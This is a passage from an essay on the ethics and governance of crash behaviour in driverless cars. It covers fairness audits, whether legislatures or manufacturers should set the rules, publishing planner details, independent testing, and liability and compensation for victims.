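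A car can pass the swap test and still be unfair. For example, a car that assumes everyone walks at 1.4 metres per second ignores age, but it underestimates how long old people take to get out of its way. Auditors therefore need to separately measure the risk to real groups, using their usual sizes and speeds. A fixed default is easier to check than a planner that minimises harm, because the car should brake the same way for everyone once a crash is unavoidable.

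### Who writes the rule, and who answers for it?

Robot A's designers thought that roboticists and ethicists should design and test such rules together. That would improve the rules but wouldn't give them the right to impose those rules on pedestrians. Gogoll and Müller favour a compulsory harm-minimising rule. Bracanović objects that the state would then be using some people merely as means, which he thinks would be wrong even if a majority voted for it. He imagines a committee that could freeze time before each crash and calmly decide whom to sacrifice, and he thinks it would wrong its victims just as much as a machine would.

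His objection is strongest against a state that orders cars to steer into some people to save others, and much weaker against a rule that cars slow down early and brake in their lane. If the legislature writes no rule, the manufacturer's engineers will decide, and pedestrians can't vote them out. The legislature should therefore write the basic rule, after hearing from the people who would bear the risk, and leave the technical details to public standards.

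D'Amato and colleagues give another reason to keep the rule in public law. If driverless cars follow the traffic code strictly, changing the code changes how they drive, which is seldom true of human drivers. A company that thinks a traffic rule is pointless should raise this with the regulator instead of programming its cars to break it. Manufacturers should also publish how their planners carry out the rule, including any weights and minimum distances. Publishing a default that ignores traits is fairly safe, because nobody can gain priority by faking a trait.

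An independent body should run the audits and choose its own test scenes, since a manufacturer that knew the scenes could train its software to pass. The law should also require cars to store rejected trajectories and their scores, so that the same body can investigate serious crashes.

The car itself can't be held morally responsible for the outcome. In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson say that machines lack the qualities needed for moral responsibility, and that the blame should fall on the people who design and build them. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) likewise treats ethics for the humans who make robots as more pressing than ethics for the robots.

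Blaming the designers for everything would be unfair if the legislature had told them what to build. A manufacturer should be liable if its car was going too fast to begin with, failed to detect someone it should have, or broke the published rule. An owner who tampers with the software should be liable for the result. Contissa and colleagues would also hold a manufacturer liable for offering a setting that lets the owner make an illegal choice.

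Some people will still die in crashes where the car did exactly what the law required. The legislature should answer for the rule at elections, but the victims' families shouldn't have to wait for an election to be compensated. Since the public chose the rule and benefits from it, an insurance fund that carmakers pay into could pay the families without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.
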